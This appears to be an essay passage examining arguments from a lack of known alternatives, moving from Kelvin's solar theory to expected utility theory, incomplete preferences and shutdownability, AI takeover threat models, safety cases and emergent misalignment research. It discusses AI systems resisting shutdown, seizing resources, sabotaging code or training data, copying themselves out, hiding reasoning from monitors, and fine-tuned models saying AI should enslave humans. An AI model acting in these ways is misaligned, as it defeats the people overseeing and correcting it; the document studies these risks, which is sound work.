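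*Presume It Not*, by Aaron Novick and Raphael Scholl, re-examines the same episode and argues that biologists have long known the risk of accepting a theory because it explains the facts best. Darwin called pangenesis a "provisional hypothesis". If other biologists were equally cautious, they pursued these theories more than they accepted them, and Stanford has shown only that some provisional ideas were wrong. A common precaution is to accept only causes for which there is independent evidence, but this isn't reliable. Kelvin defended falling meteors as the only conceivable cause of the Sun's heat that was known to exist from independent evidence.

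Another reply is that modern science searches more widely. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach estimated in 2011 that at least 80% of all scientific work had been done since 1950, because the amount of research doubles every fifteen to twenty years. Stanford's main examples come from before then. Stanford answered in 2015 that science may also have become more conservative, since researchers now depend on grants and peer review, which favour work that extends accepted theories. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Having more researchers would help most in fields where they differ in training and are free to pursue unpopular ideas.

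Other philosophers reply that old theories often survive in part. In 1989 John Worrall gave the example of Augustin Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects, which physicists kept after they gave up the ether that Fresnel believed in. Anjan Chakravartty argued in 2008 that unconceived rivals are harmless if they will preserve the parts of our theories that we have good reason to trust. Astronomers still use gravitational contraction to explain how newly forming stars heat up, and Kragh remarks that the contraction theory was arguably a mistake only as a theory of the Sun.

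It is difficult to know in advance which parts of a theory will survive. Kelvin would surely have said that the safest part of his was that the Sun's energy came from gravity. Galton, in *A Theory of Heredity*, was certain that the body consists of partly independent "organic units" and that this idea must be the foundation of the subject, with only details left to settle. Partial survival is also little help to someone who relied on the part that failed. A geologist who accepted 20 million years as the age of the Earth was wrong by a factor of more than 200, regardless of how astronomers later used the theory behind that figure.

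### Unknown rivals and dismissed rivals

Stanford's argument concerns rivals that nobody had thought of, but in several of the cases above, people knew about the eventual winner and thought little of it.

| Default | What displaced it | When the rival appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity as the source of the Sun's heat (1862) | Nuclear fusion | About 1920 |
| Pangenesis (1868) | Inheritance from a common source | 1870s |
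| Symbol systems (1975) | Neural networks | 1943 |
| Gaussian mixtures in speech recognition (until about 2012) | Neural networks | Around 1990 |
| Recurrent networks in translation (until 2017) | The transformer | 2017, from parts known since 2014 |

With both symbol systems and speech recognition, researchers had already found an alternative, neural networks, but misjudged it. Oriti suspects this often happens when scientists say there is no alternative. Their assessment was understandable, because neural networks did perform worse than symbolic programs on most tasks in 1975, and an engineer who needed a working speech recogniser in 1995 was right to use Gaussian mixtures. But researchers overlooked the hardware lottery and blamed the method for the limits of the computers.

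A field can correct this kind of error fairly easily if it has recorded why it rejected each rival, because it can then test a rival again when the reason no longer applies. A method rejected as too slow to train may be worth testing again within a few years, though one rejected for violating the second law of thermodynamics probably never will be.

Nobody can keep a record of rivals that are still unknown. At best, there are warning signs that one may exist. Kelvin's critics noticed three: evidence from another field contradicted the default, the previous defaults had failed, and the answer depended on something nobody had been able to examine.

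### What a handful of cases can show

We can't judge from these cases how often defaults turn out to be wrong, because the failures attract more attention. Philosophers write about Kelvin because he was eminent, confident and badly wrong, but hardly anyone writes about the lack of alternatives to the circulation of the blood, because that default turned out to be right.

This selection can greatly distort the apparent failure rate. Suppose there have been 1,000 defaults without a known rival, of which 900 held up and 100 failed. If people still discuss half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, the literature will contain 50 failures and 45 successes. A reader would conclude that such defaults fail more than half the time, when the true figure is 10%.

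The philosopher Moti Mizrahi drew random samples of scientific theories from reference works and found that scientists still accept most of them. Random sampling is better than choosing famous examples, but modern reference works probably favour theories that survived, and the samples weren't limited to theories that had lacked a rival. A fairer test would take the textbooks of a particular year, list every claim presented as having no known alternative, and check whether scientists still accept each one.

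Even a complete list of past defaults would count some as successes only because they haven't been overturned yet. In 1893 the astronomer Robert Ball wrote that there was no doubt whatever that Helmholtz's contraction theory gave the true source of the Sun's heat. A list compiled that year would have counted the theory as a success.

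## Is expected utility the only way to describe an advanced agent?

Economists have treated expected utility as the standard account of rational choice since the 1940s. Many AI safety researchers also use it to reason about hypothetical advanced agents (systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals). They often infer that such an agent would seek resources and resist shutdown.

The best-known defence of this habit is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field. Yudkowsky asks why a future AI would care that expected utility is popular in textbooks, and answers that a large family of theorems supports it. The theorems are supposed to show that anyone who doesn't act like an expected utility maximiser will sometimes give up something they want and get nothing in return. He compares them to spotlights on a single mathematical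 structure. He grants that expected utility has "a scattering of academic competitors", but says that none has comparable support, so anyone who needs an "interim answer" has "pretty much one obvious candidate".

The essay gives two arguments for expected utility. The first is that the theorems show what an agent loses by departing from it, which would be just as good a reason if we knew of ten other formalisms. The second, weaker argument is that no competitor has as many theorems in its favour, which is an argument from no alternatives. The number of theorems partly reflects how many mathematicians have worked on a formalism, so an old and popular one will tend to have the most. The theorems may also share an assumption, in which case ten of them may provide little more evidence than one.

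### How inconsistent choices lose money

Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They are about to receive a slice of mushroom. They pay a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swap for onion and back to mushroom for free. They end up with the mushroom slice and one penny less. Philosophers call this a money pump, and they call a course of action "dominated" if another available one was better in some way the person cares about and worse in none.

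Beliefs can cause the same trouble. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails will overvalue a ticket that gives them 0.8 of an apple on either result. They will value it at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they will trade a whole apple for it and lose 0.2 of an apple however the coin lands.

These examples show that some patterns of choice are wasteful. In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes them as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and not as theorems. The most famous actual theorem comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They considered preferences between lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

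1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% is the same in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.
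4. Continuity: if the agent prefers a holiday to a day at home, and a day at home to a broken leg, then it will risk the broken leg for the holiday when the risk is small enough, and stay at home when the risk is large enough.

The theorem does not involve money pumps. To conclude that an agent that never wastes anything maximises expected utility, someone must also show that an agent that breaks any of the four axioms will sometimes waste something.

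### Thornley's objection

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that nobody has shown that expected utility is the only way to describe an advanced agent. He went through the theorems that people in AI safety usually cite and compared what they prove with what the argument for that claim needs.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
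| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | Any link to avoidable losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose a person to certain loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any link to losses or preferences |
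| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | A reason to accept completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

The last row matters most, because Yudkowsky calls the complete class theorem "the real argument", though he admits he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book contains a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms, but Thornley points out that three of these arguments assume the remaining axiom, completeness. So most of the case depends on whether an agent with incomplete preferences must sometimes waste something.

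Completeness is a substantive assumption, even though an agent that faces two options has to do something. An agent can lack a preference in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap, and the completeness axiom rules it out.

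To see whether a gap leaves the agent worse off, let A be the egg, A-minus the same egg with a scratch, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but it has a gap between B and each of the eggs. It starts with A. Someone offers to swap A for B, and the agent might accept, because it doesn't prefer A. Then they offer to swap B for A-minus, and the agent might accept again, because it doesn't prefer B. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with a scratched egg when it could have kept the unscratched one.

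Thornley's solution is a rule against choosing any option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. The agent may still swap the egg (A) for the album, but it then refuses A-minus because that is worse than A. It keeps the album, which isn't worse than the egg.

The rule would be a disadvantage if it sometimes made the agent take an option it likes less than another on offer. Thornley proves that this can't happen if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose it gives up A for a choice between B and C, and B is worse than A, so under the rule it must take C. Taking C goes against its preferences only if C is worse than B. But then C is also worse than A, and an agent that foresaw both options would have kept A.

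### Replies in the comments

Many commenters objected to the title, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is plainly a theorem about coherent preferences. Thornley answered that people can use the term "coherence theorem" however they like, as long as they don't claim that a theorem proves agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. He seems to be right, and the more interesting replies are about whether his rule works.

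Yudkowsky replied that he would swap two goods an agent has no preference between in whichever direction completes a money pump, and the agent wouldn't object. An agent that follows Thornley's rule would object. Yudkowsky then asked for an example of a powerful system that steers the future, can't be viewed as Bayesian and isn't dominated. He was treating the lack of a known example as evidence that none is possible. That evidence was weak in 2023, because nobody could point to a powerful, general-purpose expected utility maximiser either. Newell and Simon had similarly asked more of the rivals to symbol systems than symbol systems had achieved.

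Another commenter described an agent that likes apples and bananas but has no exchange rate between them. It prefers one basket to another only if the first has more of one fruit and no less of the other. If it also follows Thornley's rule, it never accepts a basket worse than one it gave up. The example shows that the idea is consistent, but not that such an agent could be powerful.

Commenters also found a fault in the rule. Suppose an agent turns down a safe prize X for a gamble that looks better, and the gamble turns out badly. The agent then gets the chance to swap its poor winnings for something slightly worse than X. It should obviously accept, but the rule forbids the swap. Thornley agreed and amended the rule so that it applies only if no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned the earlier option down.

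A more serious problem is that Thornley's proof assumes the agent knows which trades are coming. When a commenter proposed a money pump against intransitive preferences with gaps, Thornley answered that an agent with foresight would avoid it. But he added that he had become less convinced that foresight is a fair assumption for predicting advanced AI. He also pointed out that complete preferences don't protect an agent from surprises. An agent that gives up A because it expects a better offer will regret it if the offer never comes.

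### Would an agent fill in its own gaps?

A different reply is that incomplete preferences may be possible but unstable. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that an agent with incomplete preferences behaves like a committee whose members each have a veto, and that such a committee needn't waste anything. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him otherwise. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the members would gain by signing a contract that completes the committee's preferences.

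In their example, John and David must share a pizza, and they accept a change of topping only if both of them like it. Sausage is both men's favourite and plain cheese their least favourite. The toppings in between have these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about where anchovy ranks. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes it. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. So they may never get from mushroom to pepperoni, though both would like to.

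Suppose they usually end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. They agree that John will sometimes let mushroom become anchovy and that David will equally often let anchovy become pepperoni. If each change happens 10% of the time, they end up with mushroom 20% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 50%. John's average utility rises from 2.1 to 2.2 and David's from 2.0 to 2.1. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any system with gaps of this kind has a reason to change itself until it acts like a utility maximiser.

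They acknowledge that the argument isn't fully rigorous and that it assumes John and David expect the same offers. They also note that it makes John and David oddly short-sighted, since the two plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) answers them with a more general rule than Thornley's. At each step, the agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps. It discards any plan that is worse than another still open to it. Among those left, it avoids any plan that it would earlier have ranked below another of them. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen. On this view, the waste in the pizza example comes from vetoing trades one at a time, which an agent can stop doing without filling the gaps in its preferences.

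Petersen also considers whether an agent that follows this rule for long enough will come to act as if its preferences were complete. If the agent foresees its options, it picks one of several acceptable plans and carries it out. For example, a mule that can't compare hay with water may walk towards the hay. We can then predict that it will eat the hay, but it hasn't come to prefer hay to water. If the agent doesn't know what choices lie ahead, its past decisions can partly constrain its later ones. Petersen proves that this effect has a permanent limit, and that it occurs only if new options appear.

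The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If John and David choose a plan that can't be improved for both of them, an observer can describe it as maximising some weighted average of their utilities. But the observer may need different weights for the next decision, and John and David could equally well have chosen another plan. Someone who wants an AI to have a particular gap needs to know whether training or self-modification would remove it. Wentworth and Lorell give a reason it might, but Petersen shows that it doesn't have to.

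### The rivals that exist now

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences so that they are useful but still let people switch them off. An agent with no preference between a shorter and a longer run has no reason to use resources to change when it stops. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for a suitable utility function in 2015 and failed to find one. Thornley thinks they failed because they believed coherence arguments required complete preferences, and so considered only agents that had them. If so, their trust in expected utility as the default narrowed the search for alternatives. Thornley and colleagues have since trained small agents in simple grid worlds to behave roughly as the proposal requires, but this is far from showing that it works for a highly capable system. A model with incomplete preferences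 also predicts less than expected utility does, because it doesn't determine which of several acceptable options an agent will take.

Another rival keeps preferences complete but allows imprecise probabilities. Suppose someone thinks only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 80%, and judges each option by its lowest expected value across that range. Let a dollar be one unit of utility. A ticket that pays $10 if it rains is then worth $2 to them, and so is a ticket that pays $10 if it stays dry. Tossing a fair coin to decide between the tickets is worth $5, because it gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the weather, so they prefer the toss to either ticket. An expected utility maximiser can't prefer the toss to both tickets, because it values the toss at the average of the two.

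Defenders of precise probabilities point to the complete class theorem, which implies that a good policy matches some assignment of probabilities. Their opponents answer that the theorem doesn't identify which assignment, so it can't help a person who has no grounds for choosing one. This is a fair answer, but nobody agrees on how to act on imprecise probabilities. The worst-case rule is very cautious. A popular alternative rejects an option only if another beats it on every probability in the range, so it often rejects almost nothing.

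Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, builds on the worst-case rule. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its belief over a list of hypotheses, and the usual guarantees that it will learn to do well assume that the truth is on the list. For an agent smaller than the world it lives in, the list is almost certainly a bad lot. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only part of the world, and the agent prepares for the worst in the rest. The theory includes a way to update on evidence without abandoning earlier plans. The mathematics is demanding, few people work on it, and the work remains mostly theoretical.

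The oldest rivals reject the independence axiom. Yudkowsky uses a version of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953:

- In the first choice, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million.
- In the second, most people prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million.

If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference means $1 million has more than 0.9 times the utility of $5 million, and the second means it has less. No utility function allows both preferences.

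The second choice is the same as the first with a coin toss in front of it, and Yudkowsky uses this to build a money pump. Before the toss, you pay a penny to switch from the $1 million option to the $5 million one. If the coin lands so that you get to play, you face the first choice and pay another penny to switch back, which leaves you with the option you started with and two cents less.

This works only if you abandon your plan halfway. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived independence from the requirements that people carry out their plans and that at each point they consider only what is still possible. The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected the second requirement in 1990 and defended "resolute choice", picking the best overall plan and sticking to it. A resolute person pays one penny for the $5 million gamble and keeps it, but after the toss they must turn down a guaranteed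 $1 million that they would then rather have. Thornley's rule also lets earlier options affect later choices, but under his conditions it never requires people to turn down something they would rather have.

You can also predict that you will switch back and plan around it. When the dispute over independence reopened on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, Thornley pointed out that this can still leave a person paying for something they could have kept for free. One formal theory, the economist John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility (1982), gives extra weight to some outcomes according to how they rank against the others. Quiggin meant it mainly to describe how people choose, but the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a version of it as rational. Economists have written a lot about these theories, but AI researchers have used them much less.

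Some apparent rivals are expected utility in another form. Supporters of "ergodicity economics" say that people should maximise the long-run growth of their wealth. For example, suppose a repeated bet raises your wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% a round, but one head and one tail multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run you will almost certainly be ruined. This is a good reason not to maximise expected money. But for bets that multiply your wealth like this, maximising growth is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm is a standard utility function.

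Defenders of the independence axiom can also explain away real rivals to expected utility by redescribing the outcomes. They can say that winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed million differs from simply winning nothing, because it comes with regret. Sometimes this is a sensible description of what people care about. But if they can explain any reversal this way, no behaviour could ever violate the axiom.

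### A model, a prediction and a norm

Expected utility is no longer the only candidate, and it wasn't quite the only one in 2017, since resolute choice and rank-dependent utility were already decades old. Yudkowsky set those two aside because they had fewer theorems behind them. Oriti finds this sort of prior judgement behind most claims of having no alternative. There had also been little search for rivals suited to AI. In a 2021 discussion that Thornley quotes, Yudkowsky says only that people have "occasionally looked for alternatives".

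Expected utility is still the best developed of these formalisms and usually the easiest to use. It can also describe any behaviour. Someone who keeps paying to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if they care about flavours, but getting what they want if they care about the sequence of swaps. So it is trivially true that every advanced agent can be described as a utility maximiser, unless we specify what the agent cares about. Once we do, a formalism that allows gaps in the agent's preferences may fit better, as it does for a committee whose members haven't agreed on a contract.

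The prediction that advanced AI will maximise expected utility needs evidence about AI systems. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that a utility function fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. This partly supports the prediction, but a forced choice can't by itself show whether a model is indifferent between two outcomes or has no ranking of them. Telling these apart requires improving one outcome slightly and checking whether the model then reliably picks it, as an indifferent model would. Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) found that the longer models reason and act, the more their failures vary from one attempt to the next, though critics thought the paper overstated its case. Erratic failures would make expected utility a worse description of these systems, but they wouldn't improve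 the case for any rival description.

It seems reasonable to expect a highly capable agent to avoid obvious waste wherever its training has rewarded efficiency, and so to look roughly like an expected utility maximiser in those areas. But this gives us little reason to expect it to have complete preferences about everything, including how long it runs. Thornley accepts that agents trained in the standard way may turn out to be expected utility maximisers for other reasons, and that agents that aren't could still be dangerous.

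The case for expected utility as a norm is strongest when a person cares about one countable thing. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. An administrator who spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, and refuses $100,000 for a dialysis machine that would save three people, could save more lives by moving the money. To avoid such mistakes, the administrator has to act as if each life had roughly the same price throughout the budget. If the administrator also cares about patients' dignity and has no rate for trading it against lives, the same reasoning still rules out any budget that another would beat on both counts, but it doesn't require the administrator to adopt such a rate.

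## Do the known threat models cover the ways AI could go wrong?

In the best-known threat model in AI safety, a single agent far more capable than people takes control of the world's resources to achieve a goal that nobody meant to give it. Researchers have since described many other ways AI could cause serious harm, and people draw opposite conclusions from the list. Some think a takeover is likely because nobody has told an equally detailed story in which things go well. Others think a particular AI system is safe because its developer has ruled out every danger on the list.

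### No known way to make it safe

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for the pessimistic conclusion in an introductory essay, *The Problem*. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively. Most of their case is a positive argument that would stand or fall however many alternatives we knew of:

1. AI will become far more capable than people, because nothing makes progress stop at the human level.
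2. Very capable AI will pursue goals persistently, because finishing long and difficult tasks means working around obstacles.
3. Its goals will differ from the ones its developers wanted, because training rewards behaviour and gives developers no way to install a motive or check that it is there.
4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and control, and people would be in the way.

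This argument is stronger for not needing a detailed story of the takeover, since every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. MIRI thinks no one can predict what such an AI would do, but denies that this makes good and bad outcomes equally likely. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can't predict the winning number either, but will almost certainly lose.

The lack of alternatives matters when MIRI considers possible workarounds. Isolating the AI completely would make it useless, and it would probably notice attempts to deceive it. Other AI systems asked to solve the problem might have the wrong goals too. People might hope that the AI would find it worthwhile to trade with them, but people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. MIRI sees no "viable quick fixes or workarounds". It expects that safe ways to build such an AI exist in principle, but it doesn't expect anyone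 to find one soon.

MIRI is right that a failed search for a method is evidence that the problem is hard, but the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was. MIRI has worked on the problem for two decades, but for most of that time few other people did, and there were no capable models to experiment on. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a workable method is within reach, and that the search so far had a 20% chance of finding it. The failure lowers the first chance from 50% to 44%. If the risk of disaster is 10% with a method within reach and 80% without one, the total risk rises from 45% to 49%.

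Nearly all of the pessimism therefore has to come from the 80%, the belief that AI would probably be disastrous without a method nobody has yet found. The lottery comparison supports that belief only if training picks goals somewhat as a lottery picks numbers. Developers train models on human writing, and they correct behaviour they dislike, so even if most possible goals would be terrible for us, the likely ones may not be. MIRI replies that correction changes behaviour without changing the underlying goals, and gives human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people ended up wanting sweet food. The worry is reasonable, but evolution is a single example, and developers can inspect and retrain their models in ways that evolution could not.

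The lack of a detailed story in which AI goes well adds very little evidence that it will go badly. Nobody in 1950 could have described how the world would avoid nuclear war for the next 75 years, because the outcome depended on many unforeseeable decisions and accidents.

### Ruling out every danger on the list

Developers can write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

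*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes how a developer could argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. A red team, a group assigned to find weaknesses, lists the strategies by which the model or its users could cause one. For each strategy, the team designs a test task that any model able to carry out the strategy could complete. If the model fails every task, even after training meant to help it succeed, the developer concludes that it is incapable of causing a catastrophe.

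That conclusion also needs the premise that the red team's list is good enough. Clymer and colleagues say this could be hard to justify because the team is unlikely to think of every strategy. For example, users may connect the model to other software in a way the team never tried. Clymer and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, that the team be about as good at finding strategies as the people and AI systems it is worried about. This is more realistic, but it still requires a judgement about strategies nobody has found, and a public model may have millions of users looking for them.

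Anthropic (2025) published a real example, a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would cause a catastrophe through sabotage. The report covers nine "pathways", including planting hidden weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models, copying itself out of the company and manipulating government decisions. For each one, Anthropic lists reasons to think the risk is low. In a short section called "Other Pathways", it acknowledges that there are many more and that nobody understands the full range well.

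Anthropic argues that the same evidence would largely rule out any severe pathway missing from its list, which it doesn't claim is complete. Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide what it was doing on them, and showed no sign of stable dangerous goals. If a model can't carry out long secret plans, there is no need to list every such plan it might attempt.

The best version of the argument by elimination relies on general limits on what a model can do, because these also protect against dangers that nobody has named. That protection lasts only while the model remains limited, and Anthropic expects later models to be able to subvert many of the tests it used. Anthropic also says that the evidence gives less reassurance about harm from a single action, which requires neither long planning nor much concealment.

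In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, accepted the argument that low risk on all nine pathways indicated low risk overall. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might be reasoning in misaligned ways too simple to show up in its written reasoning, though METR thought this unlikely. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be more. That inference is sensible, because each missed item is evidence about how well the search worked, even if the item is harmless. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

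Some safety engineers object to the whole approach. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say that safety cases for AI present a system as safe because its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because test planes didn't crash. They want developers to identify and reduce hazards from the start of a project until the system is retired. This would help, but engineers can design hazards out of an engine because they understand how it works. Nobody yet understands large neural networks nearly as well, so AI developers have to depend more on testing.

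### The limit set by unlisted dangers

Suppose the dangers on a developer's list carry a 10% chance of disaster, and everything missing from the list carries another 5%. If the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the total risk is 14.5%. The developer can then spend its effort in several ways:

| What the developer does | Risk from listed dangers | Risk from unlisted dangers | Total risk |
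|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Removes nine-tenths of the listed risk | 1% | 5% | 6.0% |
| Removes all of the listed risk | 0% | 5% | 5.0% |
| Halves every risk, listed or not | 5% | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| Removes all of the listed risk and halves the rest | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Addressing the listed threats is very valuable at first, but even doing so perfectly can't bring the total risk below 5%. Reducing it further requires safeguards that don't depend on knowing the danger in advance, such as releasing a model gradually or being able to withdraw it quickly.

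The 5% is the chance that something missing from the list causes a disaster. The chance that the list is incomplete is probably close to 100%. Someone might arrive at 5% by assuming a 50% chance that the list lacks a serious danger, and a 10% chance that such a danger would cause a disaster before anyone stopped it.

Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable risk of catastrophe over the period a system is in use. To meet that standard, a developer would have to show that unlisted dangers contribute less than 0.1%. Engineers can estimate a dam's total risk from past dam failures, but AI has no comparable record. If 3,000 similar releases had all gone well, we could be 95% confident that the risk per release was below about 0.1%. There have been far fewer releases than that, and each new model differs from the last. Anthropic said it didn't understand the risk pathways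 well enough to agree on a precise probability.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend writing down a "completeness claim" wherever an argument depends on having identified all the relevant cases. They also calculated that, in a small piece of a safety case with seven independent components, 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component. If one component is a completeness claim and the developer is only 90% sure of it, confidence in the conclusion can't exceed 90%, however certain the other six are.

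Reviewers often fail to notice what a list leaves out, as mechanics did in the fault tree experiments. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the design flaws that caused the fire, partly because people assumed that an aircraft that had flown for years must be safe. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which focus on how a system could fail.

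Clymer and colleagues want regulators to read a risk case from independent experts alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that British authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. But someone can be paid to argue the other side without writing a risk case, and Barrett and colleagues give an example where this worked, in which outside reviewers discovered that a missile defence system could launch by accident. One of the people involved thought the reviewers found this partly because, unlike the developers, they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

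### How the list grew

In the early 2010s, most writing about catastrophic AI risk concerned a single agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could instead come to do everything people do through a large collection of services, which he called "Comprehensive AI Services". Each service would work on a bounded task, which might be designing circuits or translating documents, and some would develop new services. None would need long-term goals. The dangers would then include misuse and the way the services interact, as well as agents that someone chose to build.

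*Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, offered another picture, based on language models. A model trained to predict text can continue a speech by a kindly doctor or by a murderer without sharing the aims of either. On this view, the model is more like a machine for running characters than like any one of them, and it matters a great deal which character a prompt or a round of training brings out.

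Each picture was only partly right. Companies built agents from general-purpose models instead of the specialised services Drexler had emphasised. They also trained their models to play one fairly stable character. But Drexler and janus both showed that the single agent was not the only coherent way to imagine advanced AI. As with expected utility, the single-agent picture seemed to have no rivals partly because few people had looked for any.

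*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without an AI attack, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Companies that depend less on human workers may also use their wealth to change laws and culture in ways that weaken people's influence further.

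The idea had forerunners. In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that unrestrained competition could slowly eliminate the kinds of life that people care about. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a future in which society pursues what is easy to measure until people can no longer steer it. Kulveit and colleagues added an account of how the economy, culture and government could each make the problem worse in the other two.

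Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, writes that many people consider only one threat model, an AI escaping human control, and dismiss the entire risk because they find that implausible. Nielsen thinks the basic problem is the power that very capable AI would provide, whether people or machines use it. For example, it might help a religious cult design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about an apocalypse in the 1990s but lacked the competence.

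Nielsen's broader category is harder to dismiss, but it gives less guidance on what to work on. Someone worried about a rogue agent knows to study the goals of AI systems, while someone worried about "dangerous power" might reasonably work on vaccines, laws, screening DNA orders or many other things. Nielsen also argues that making AI easier to control may increase the danger by making it more profitable to build.

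Adding a threat model to the list shouldn't always increase our estimate of the total risk. If we had already set aside 5% for unlisted dangers, some of that probability should move to the new one. But finding a serious danger after years of searching also suggests that the search was weaker than we thought, and that the 5% may have been too low.

### Bad code and broader misbehaviour

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that few people seem to have expected. They took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The trained model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its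 answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a class.

Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven misalignment that follows narrow training. The training doesn't have to involve code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% for a model narrowly trained on medicine, 34.5% for one trained on finance and 27.3% for one trained on sports. Each model answered 168 unrelated prompts eight times.

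*Position* (2026), a paper critical of much research on misalignment, reports a smaller effect from training data that wasn't malicious. After training on aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of coherent answers (54 of 918) counted as misaligned. After training on preferences about toilet humour and the like, 4.5% did (47 of 1,039). Another AI model scored the answers, and some of those counted as misaligned may have been merely strange, so these low rates are harder to interpret than Betley's. If the rates are right, removing malicious examples from training data isn't enough to prevent the problem.

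Before publishing the original result, Betley's team showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results very surprising. But parts of the idea were already known. In 2024, other teams had shown that models trained to exploit flaws in one task could go on to exploit flaws in others. *Simulators* also makes the result easier to understand, since a model trained to hide flaws in code may be learning to play the sort of character who would do that. Few people seem to have used this explanation to predict the result beforehand.

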